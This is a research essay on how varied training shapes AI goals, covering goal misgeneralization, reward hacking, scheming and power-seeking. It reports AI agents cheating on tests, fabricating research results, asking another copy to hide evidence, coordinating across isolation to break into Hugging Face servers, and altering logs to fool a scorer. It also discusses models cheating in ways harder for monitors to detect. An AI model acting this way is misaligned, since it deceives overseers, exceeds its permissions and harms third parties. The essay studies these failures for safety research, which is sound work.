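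Later agents extended these skills. *AdA*, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), plays in a second version of XLand where some rules may be hidden from the players. It can get several trials at the same task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can use what it learns by experimenting in one trial in the next. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for commercial-style video games and other virtual worlds. In two games that it had never trained on, it outperformed its predecessor, which in one of them could generally do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object. The paper also suggests that the agent's first attempts were approaching those of people who had played video games but not these ones.

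These measure skill at stated tasks. An agent could do well on them with any of several goals, as long as those goals led to the same behaviour in the games it played. To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers have to build situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

### Coins, corners and the wrong kind of variety

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Software can generate any number of levels, and agents trained on enough of them learn to play nearly perfectly on all levels.

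Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to separate an agent's skill from its goal. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but does not pursue the intended goal.

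The hundred thousand levels varied a great deal, but only in their obstacles. In the terms of the toy calculation, "towards the coin" and "towards the right" were both strong shared features, and every level rewarded both. Langosco and colleagues think the failure requires this sort of variety, because an agent needs robust skills to pursue the wrong goal competently. An agent that trains on only a few levels memorises sequences of moves and does nothing sensible elsewhere.

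They then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. When just 2 per cent of levels were changed this way, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. These rates should be compared with those of an agent that cannot see the coin, since any agent that runs through a level will collect some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, makes this comparison. An agent that had always found the coin on the right during training collected it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 random-coin levels, while the baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

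Small variations sometimes helped less. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at varying spots within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer reliably predicted where the cheese was.

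The yellow gem experiment that Cotra cited comes from the same paper, but the agent had trained on a yellow diagonal line, not a gem. It later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Training had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from a bias in the network or the training method.

One finding suits the shard account particularly well. The training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come, both built on a shared network. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran past the positions the critic valued most and straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. Training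 on one task with one reward had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin in a single system.

That result also shows how hard it is to call what these agents learned a goal. An agent that keeps running to the right after passing the end of the level behaves as if it has a habit of moving right, and no outcome at the far side seems to guide it. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent with some objective or a fixed rule better explains the agent's movements. It worked on simple paths they constructed in a small grid, but they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the behaviour be consistent with a goal, so a policy can meet its definition with no internal representation of one. These experiments therefore show which general disposition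 prevailed, but leave open whether it was a goal or a heuristic.

### How much variety, and where

Shah and colleagues give a clear example of more varied training correcting a fault. In their game, an agent collects apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes experienced plenty of moments without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps.

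The short-trained agent's skill got it into trouble, because it had often destroyed all the monsters by about step 25. In another game, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it was good at chopping, it usually wiped out the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. Designers can add variety to cover the situations a weak policy reaches, but some important situations appear only when the policy is strong.

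Varied training can also fail to vary the feature that matters. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. The agent learned to follow a partner who knew the order. When they paired it with a partner who took the wrong order, it still followed and kept losing points, even though it could observe its past rewards. Training had varied the order but never the partner's reliability. A language model showed a similar pattern without any reinforcement in the experiment. The researchers gave it ten worked examples of a dialogue about sums, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. When a sum had no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?".

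Training may fail to correct a substitute goal if too few levels distinguish it from the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if the two goals call for different behaviour in it. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that follows the substitute completely. For example, if a mouse is meant to reach cheese that is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100, always going to the corner lowers its average score by at most 0.01, so training may never correct it.

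The experiments used three small grid games, two about a mouse and cheese and one about keys and chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the wrong goal persisted in two of the games until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game 1 per cent was enough, compared with 2 per cent in CoinRun. The share needed seems to vary between games, and a few exceptions in a large curriculum may not be enough to remove a wrong goal.

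Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels with high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so the method trains it on more of those levels until it stops ignoring the cheese. An ideal version provably rules out any wrong goal that does badly anywhere in the space of levels. In practice, all the methods they tried succeeded with 1 per cent of distinguishing levels in a game where random training had needed about 10 per cent. The best one succeeded at every share they tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each level. Without that help, it did worse than random training in the keys-and-chests game.

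The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the goals lead to different actions. This is easy to arrange in a maze. In the work that Cotra described, the cases that show which goal a model has are often ones where an answer sounds good but is wrong, and human raters make mistakes on these. If the raters reward the convincing wrong answer, seeking out more such cases would strengthen the goal of sounding convincing.

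### A patchwork that fits training

Even if training is varied, the reward is reliable and the policy scores nearly perfectly, several quite different sets of motives could explain the score. In 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to distinguish among them. The model starts from cognitive patterns, which are any parts of a network's processing that drive its actions. It is then used to identify which patterns, through the actions they cause in training, do most to ensure their own influence once the system is in use.

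A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three prominent answers. Fitness-seekers want that influence for itself, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward. Schemers seek influence as a way to achieve some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges have no such overall aim. They have a set of motives that happen to fit the training tasks, such as writing in the expected answers to a software test or telling users what they like to hear, and they pursue each for its own sake.

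A kludge is a patchwork of habits that scores as well in training as a schemer or a fitness-seeker. If there is one best way to behave in training, all three behave that way, and all three exploit any flaw in the scoring. Cheating on a test therefore doesn't show that a model is motivated by the score, since it may just have a motive for making tests pass. The three would differ once the system was in use. A schemer might try to disable human oversight, and a more capable fitness-seeker could find inventive new ways to achieve its goals. According to the follow-up, a kludge is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently, because its motives suit only the circumstances that produced them.

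Cotra's argument about coverage is a strong objection to the kludge, a patchwork of narrow motives. A policy can easily have a separate motive for each of three training tasks. With thousands of tasks, many of them unlike any before, the patchwork would leave gaps, and a policy with a more general aim would outscore it. But the motives in a patchwork can be broad. "Make the tests pass", "agree with the user" and "leave the file tidy" could together cover a very large number of office tasks, and the toy calculation would favour each one for the same reason that it favours a single shared goal. On this reading, variety would reduce the number of motives and broaden each one, but it might never reduce them to one.

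Like Cotra, the follow-up draws on human evolution. Curiosity, the wish for status and a taste for risk influence nearly everything a person does and are not habits tied to particular tasks. People differ in how strong each motive is, so some become researchers and others become entrepreneurs or criminals.

The model considers only how selection in training shapes an AI's motives, which the follow-up describes as a serious omission. An AI that reflects on what it wants might change its mind, and this could matter more than selection. Culture may matter too, as it has for humans, once AI systems can remember, communicate with one another and stay coherent over long periods. According to the follow-up, current systems lose coherence in very long contexts, with errors that accumulate and often go uncorrected.

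## Whether the score itself becomes the common goal

Training tasks can vary in subject, tools and judge, but every episode ends in a score. If varied training strengthens whatever the tasks have in common, pursuing the score is an obvious candidate for the goal they all reinforce. In 2022 this claim was about hypothetical systems, but since 2025 evaluators have found widely used models pursuing scores in ways their users plainly did not want, so there is now evidence to test it against.

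### The training game

The argument starts from situational awareness, which means that a model knows it is a trained model, knows how people train, test and use it, and can use this knowledge. Cotra described this as a matter of degree. A computer-controlled character in a video game has none. GPT-3 could repeat that it was a language model built by OpenAI, but could not reliably use the fact. A dog knows that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a student of English may know how a professor's politics affect the marks. Cotra expected Alex to understand its position better than the student does, because it would have read about machine learning, done machine-learning work, and spent much of its training with people who wanted it to know that it was an AI.

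A policy with that knowledge can work out what a judge will reward. Ngo found an early sign of this skill in GPT-3. He described a task in which reviewers score each answer by whether they think it is correct, told GPT-3 that the reviewer was a conspiracy theorist, and asked what it should say about the first Moon landing. GPT-3 chose the answer that nobody had ever landed there. It had only been trained to predict text, so this shows that it could identify the answer a reviewer would reward, but not that it had the goal of scoring well.

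Ngo then asked which goals training would strengthen once a policy understood its situation. Training would slightly weaken honesty and obedience wherever the scoring was wrong, as in Christiano's objection to Turner. Goals about the supervision itself, such as getting the highest rating the judge will give, would be "reinforced more consistently than any other goals", because a policy with them always takes the chance to get more reward.

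Suppose, as an invented example, that honest work earns full marks in 90 of 100 training tasks, that raters prefer flattery in 6, and that the automatic tests share one flaw in the other 4. A policy that works out what will score well in each task could get full marks in all 100. So could a policy that works honestly in the 90, flatters raters in the 6 and exploits the flaw in the tests in the 4, and this second policy needs no concept of a score. If the first policy guesses wrong in three tasks, the second does better. So Ngo's argument favours score-seeking mainly where new ways of earning undeserved marks keep turning up, which is more likely when the tasks are more varied.

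Cotra expected other remedies, like varied tasks, to change only Alex's tactics. If Magma used more thoughtful raters, Alex would learn what they still missed. If Magma planted temptations and penalised Alex for giving in, Alex would learn to guess which ones were planted. Honesty could at most earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never noticed a case where dishonesty earned more. Some people had suggested to her that honesty is a simpler strategy, which training might settle on even if it earned somewhat less reward. She thought it reckless to bet that training would be powerful enough to produce a transformative AI but too weak to push it from honesty to a strategy that earned more.

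"The score" is ambiguous. Cotra listed several things Alex might care about if it cared about reward: the number in Magma's records, the act of a person entering it, or people's belief that Alex is doing well. These almost always occur together in training, so training does little to determine which one Alex comes to care about. To become the common goal, the score also has to be a shared feature, in the sense of the toy calculation. A model that has read about machine learning has a concept that covers a won chess game, a rating for an essay and a passed software test, but it might still handle them separately.

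### Wanting the score, or knowing many tricks

A policy can learn to exploit the people who score it without having a concept of them. Ngo recalled a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball, and people scored what they saw. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. The policy need not have represented the people watching to learn this.

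*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reserves the term reward-seeker for a model with situational awareness that has learned to model its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and aims at the grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended.

The rival explanation is that the model has learned many separate tricks, and such a model can score just as well on familiar tasks as one that pursues the score itself. The two should behave differently when someone changes the scoring but not the task.

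| Change | A model that aims at the score | A model with many learned tricks |
|---|---|---|
| A judge with different tastes marks the same work | It adapts the work to the new judge | It repeats what earned marks before |
| The scoring has an unfamiliar flaw | It looks for the flaw and uses it | It tries an old trick, or misses the flaw |
| An old trick now lowers the score | It drops the trick once it understands this | It goes on using the trick until training removes it |
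| The model has good reason to believe that nobody will score the work | It has no reason left to cheat | It still cheats if the task looks familiar |

The division is less clear in practice, because a trick, like any motive in a kludge, can apply broadly. The habit of finding whatever grades the work and working out what passes would be useful in thousands of programming tasks. A policy with that habit would look like a reward-seeker on every software benchmark, and its behavior might differ from a reward-seeker's only where there was no grader to find.

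The reasoning that some models write out before they answer provides another kind of evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites work by Anthropic, among others, which found that several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted at some points in training, without special prompting. Such reasoning is hard to explain as a blind reflex, but it doesn't show that the models chose their answers to satisfy the grader.

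*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies models after training has rewarded misbehaviour. The researchers give a model a request from someone claiming to be one of its graders. A second model then reads the first model's private reasoning and records whether it mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader's scores or wishes as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. A model could mention the grader without giving its scores or wishes as a reason to comply, and only giving that reason is a sign that the prospect of a score influenced it.

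### Cheating on tests that carried no reward

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran OpenAI's 2025 model o3 on software and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of harder research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, it cheated in every run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 did similar things, so METR did not think the behaviour was limited to one developer's models.

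METR pointed out that nothing in these runs rewarded the models. Its explanation was that they had learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and had carried the behaviour over to tests that resembled training. This is the kind of generalization across tasks that both sides were arguing about in 2022.

o3 often knew what it was doing. After it had planned to cheat on one task, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably thought its conduct was acceptable. Agents in older games may have had no idea what their designers wanted, and the CoinRun agent certainly had no means of saying so. With o3, ignorance is not a good explanation.

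METR also tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating, adding one of four to a research task and running each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instruction said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thought o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived. A model governed by the goal "do what this prompt asks" would have stopped, so some other motive was stronger, at least on this task.

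This doesn't establish that the model was pursuing the score. A model seeking a high score would ignore an instruction that left the scoring unchanged, but so would a model repeating an ingrained trick. The uneven rates also fit both explanations. On RE-Bench, o3 could see all the scoring code, so it may have seen a way to exploit the code for a higher score, or the code may simply have triggered a habit. METR added that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and used different supporting software.

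One case looks much more like habit. In a set of programming-contest tasks, o3 often assumed it could access stored answers and tried to read them, though there were none to read. METR was unsure whether to call this cheating, but did so because past cheating in training might well have instilled the behaviour. A mistaken belief about the task could also have produced it, but a model would be likely to make that mistake if it had often had access to the answers in earlier tasks.

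*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small study that adapted METR's task and several others, also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7. If general-purpose models from the same period differ this much, the variety of their training tasks can't be the only thing that determines how strongly they tend to cheat. Another likely cause is how easy it was to cheat on each developer's training tasks, though the study didn't test this.

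### Counting the cheats

By June 2026 cheating had become common enough to make one measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as raising the score by using bugs in the test environment or strategies that the task ruled out. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

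| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a sound measure of what the model could do. The middle row has such a wide interval because every attempt at several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate involved cheating, so excluding those attempts left no data for these tasks. A model that cheats when honest work is unlikely to succeed would produce this pattern, whether it cheats by calculation or by habit. METR also warned that the wording of its instructions could affect how often the model cheated.

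OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, R&D World reported. In 2022, Ngo had imagined that a policy that learned to value compelling findings might fabricate results. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct.

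URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a second-hand summary of an earlier METR report, gives an example with a human audience. An agent that had cheated to reach its solution widened a confidence interval to make the result look plausible, and reasoned about human review as it did so. If the summary is accurate, the agent adjusted its output to a particular judge, as the table above predicts for a reward-seeker. A fixed trick would not easily produce this behavior.

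METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, so the model has less pressure to hide its intentions there. METR published under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text, but said the review had not changed its conclusions.

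### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task, on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

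Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. One of the METR investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had described the training game four years earlier. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that she had expected to find that the agents were after answer keys. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported that they were.

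The agents already had a way to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would check how each agent got its answer. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

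The investigators examined the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60 of them. About 30 others were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Many had several motives: 66 also showed a broader interest in shared tools or access, 44 were exploring to see what turned up, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

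The episode is better evidence about score-seeking than METR's earlier tests for two reasons. The first is that many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken that way. An agent that cared only about doing the task as set would have had no reason to continue once it concluded that the task was impossible, whereas an agent that cared about passing would still have had a reason to seek a passing score. The agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. Turner's strict definition of a reward optimizer also requires that the agent prefer the reward even when it could finish the task.

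Second, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't using one that checked how they had got their answers, so they could have passed with the simple trick of handing in the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to satisfy a check they had wrongly inferred from the test's description. Acting on a model of the grader misled them, as in the invented example where a policy that reasons about scores falls behind one that only knows the tricks. The instructions had told them that answers obtained in any way but the intended one would fail. Many seem to have treated this as information about the scoring rather than as a limit on what they should do.

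Concern for their own scores does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. One with a very large budget left agreed to such a test after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chance of passing was already close to zero. Another called off an experiment because the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit. An agent sure of failing loses little by helping, but it also has no score-related reason to help. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which could have given them a separate motive. This mixture of motives resembles Cotra's "complex alien psychology" and the competing shards of Pope and Turner more than a single drive.

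The agents generally knew they were outside the limits of their task. A few held back on particular steps, and one refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. At least a fifth showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the records even though some of the attackers were copies of it. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives closely. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some of the agents' motives.

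### A general drive or a task-bound one

The case for a general drive is that the behaviour appeared outside the tasks where it was learned. o3 cheated on tests that gave it no reward. The ExploitGym agents had many different tasks but converged on one project, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped with all of them. They also crossed limits they could state and entered systems unrelated to their assignments. Habits tied to particular training tasks could not easily produce behaviour this organised, since no single past task is likely to have looked much like it.

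The agents also had a goal, by the test that separates goals from heuristics. They represented an outcome, a pass, and changed course as they learned more about how to get it. A leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs its group had to break, and seemed to lose interest when the search showed no connection.

This last detail also supports the other reading. The coordinator wanted access for the sake of the task, and showed less interest in it once it no longer helped with the task. Almost everything in the agents' reasoning refers to this test and its scorer. Cotra wrote that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term plan against people. They wanted to score well on the current task, just as an agent in XLand wanted whatever goal it had received two minutes earlier.

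A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives this some support. It describes persistence as a valuable trait that can amplify misalignment, and reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. But persistence doesn't explain the choice of target. An agent could be just as persistent in looking for an honest solution, or in showing that none existed.

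These cases best fit a motive to score well on whatever task the agent is doing. The motive is general in that it applies to almost any task with a score, persists despite instructions against it, and can lead an agent to use far more extensive means than the task requires, but its goal is limited to the score on the current task. Varied training would naturally produce such a motive, because a high score in the current episode was the one thing rewarded in every episode. These cases can't show whether the motive includes an interest in the training signal itself, apart from a test's visible score, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no opportunity to choose between the two.

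The two readings also imply different results from correction. If models have separate tricks, developers can remove each one with a penalty, and cheating should gradually decline. If models aim at the score, penalties also teach them which kinds of cheating people notice. Cotra predicted in 2022 that penalising a failed attempt to escape human control would select for patience. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI had found something similar on a smaller scale, when models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder for a monitor to detect. Reinforcement could have this effect even if models don't aim at the score, because a penalty removes the visible cheats and leaves the hidden ones. METR's advice, which suits either case, is to fix the flaw in the scoring when a monitor catches a cheat, and not to punish the model.

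Training had some part in this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how much this contributed to the attack, because that question was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. They also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't test whether it still cheated with a different scorer or none.

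## Whether useful means such as resources become goals in themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass one test, and they took over servers because access might help them do so. Predictions about capable AI often start from behaviour like this, and they tend to combine two claims. The first is that resources, access and influence help with almost any large goal, so a policy with such a goal will seek them as instrumental goals. The second is that if getting access or money precedes reward in task after task, the policy may start to value it for its own sake, as a terminal goal, and keep gathering it where it serves no other goal.

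A policy can fit the first claim without fitting the second. Such a policy would give up the servers once they stopped helping with the test, and one of the leading agents seems to have behaved in much the same way.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first claim its standard form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Ngo counted survival among these aims, repeating the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. He also listed resources and new technology.

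In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express this idea mathematically, treating power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a given state of its world, they assign random rewards to all the states, calculate the most reward the agent could collect from then on, and average over the possible assignments.

In their example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it cannot go back. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets that one state's reward repeatedly, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two places, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them, so its power there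 is in between (7/12 if later rewards count as much as early ones).

Turner and colleagues connect power to behaviour by shuffling a set of rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. The highest reward lands on shutdown in one shuffle out of ten, and in the other nine the best policy avoids shutdown. Similarly, most of the reward functions that someone could write for Pac-Man make it best not to walk straight into a ghost, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

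The theorems apply to optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. The paper acknowledges that agents see only part of the world in most real tasks, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward. Its claim that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture.

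Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), from optimal policies to a wide range of ways of making decisions, provided that someone could redirect the decision-maker towards other outcomes by changing its settings. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that the prediction holds for trained networks "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". About a month later, he argued in his essay on reward that they mostly don't.

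Ngo had already told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies. He said that a human following the optimal policy would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, which does not help predict what people do. He added that an agent acts on the goals it has learned, and that the goals a network is likely to learn may look very different from reward functions drawn at random from all possible ones. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. He still thought the theorems had some relevance to agents that plan internally towards a goal.

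### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argues that agents will pursue power because it is useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks this inference fails. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may turn down a means that serves one of them. Thorstad argues that a prediction of catastrophe requires showing that agents will seek power to an extreme degree, however much it harms humanity, and he finds no argument that shows this.

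Thorstad also objects to judging what an agent will choose by counting how many shuffled versions of its rewards favour each option. If the single shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, the same theorem would imply that most assignments of reward favour going in. A sensible agent would presumably see that this is equivalent to shutdown. If so, the number of states on each side is not a good guide to what the agent would choose. Similarly, Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions of his values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

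This is a fair criticism of the theorems as forecasts. They show that power is useful for a great many possible goals, but not which goals training tends to produce.

Ngo's 2022 report answers the bank example. He expected scruples such as obedience to weaken as policies became more capable, because a clever enough policy finds ways around them. An AI that has learned to obey people might manipulate them into giving only the orders that suit it. Thorstad has more confidence in what language models already understand. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. Its refusal is weak evidence of how models act, since o3 planned to cheat in METR's tests even though it could tell the user wouldn't want it to.

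Thorstad also asks whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity, which is a much larger question than the one here. Much weaker assumptions are enough to predict that an agent will take a bigger budget or wider permissions than its job requires, as people often do at work.

### How a means could turn into an end

Reinforcement credits every action that comes before a reward, so if a policy gains access or gathers information early in most tasks, training will strengthen that step in most tasks. The earlier toy calculation suggests that the shared part of this tendency will grow with the number of tasks. The update does not record why the step was useful, so the policy could learn that access is useful when the files are locked, or it could learn to seek access for its own sake.

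Ngo thought policies might come to value curiosity, control over their surroundings and money as goals in themselves. Engineers sometimes deliberately include measures of curiosity or control in the reward, a practice called intrinsic motivation. He found it plausible that policies would value such things even where they were only correlated with reward.

Training may also do very little to stop a policy from acquiring resources it doesn't need. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 tasks require extra access, the other 40 don't, and getting access takes one step. A policy that never gets access fails 60 tasks, and training soon changes that. A policy that always gets it finishes the other 40 tasks one step late. If it loses 1 per cent of the reward on each of those tasks, it loses only 0.4 per cent overall, so training puts little pressure on it to request access only when needed.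 Deducting a tenth of the reward for each needless request would raise the overall loss to more than 4 per cent and make that pressure about ten times as strong.

A small example comes from a study of misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues. As Thorstad describes it, an agent learned to open chests with keys, and picking up keys became a goal alongside opening chests. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Every chest it opened in training had needed a key, so picking up keys had always earned credit. Thorstad doubts that a language model would do the same, since any current one can explain why it would be a mistake.

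Even this agent may only have had a reflex for grabbing keys. To show that it represented having keys as valuable, researchers would have to block its usual way of getting them and see whether it found another. An agent with a general desire for resources should also want things that serve the same purpose as keys in other games, and testing that would take more than one game.

Evolution is the usual comparison. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions a common explanation of why animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play, though both are only indirectly related to genetic fitness. An animal that finds eating rewarding in itself learns much faster than one rewarded only for having grandchildren. But animals are born with the food reward that evolution gave them, while a policy that came to value money would learn to do so during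 its own training. That is closer to how people come to value money. Some people keep accumulating it long after they have more than they could spend, but even they may not value it for itself, because it may still bring them security or status.

The main counter-argument comes from shard theory. If a shard is active only in contexts like those that rewarded it, an agent that learned to request administrator rights while repairing software would want them for similar tasks, but not while editing a poem. This argument is convincing when training is narrow. But as training grows more varied, access may be rewarded in nearly every context the agent meets, and a shard that is active almost everywhere is hard to distinguish from a general goal.

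Varied tasks can also keep access from becoming a goal in itself. If access helps in some tasks and lowers reward in others, the policy learns to check which case it is in. The keys-and-chests agent, by contrast, seems never to have had a reason in training to leave a key uncollected. The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether enough of them penalize gathering more than the task requires.

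### When the reward pays for the means

In the cases so far, the reward was correct but the policy learned the wrong thing from it. Marklund and colleagues study a different mistake, in which the reward itself gives credit for means. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an AI assistant should cook her more vegetables. If she only wants to be healthy, she might prefer a healthier ice cream. A system that learns a reward from her choices can easily treat vegetables as her end goal.

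They represent the mistake with an equation. Let *r* be what the person really values in each state, and let V\* be how good a state is as a starting point for the future, compared with the average under the best policy. The mistaken reward is, up to scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

where β is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1.

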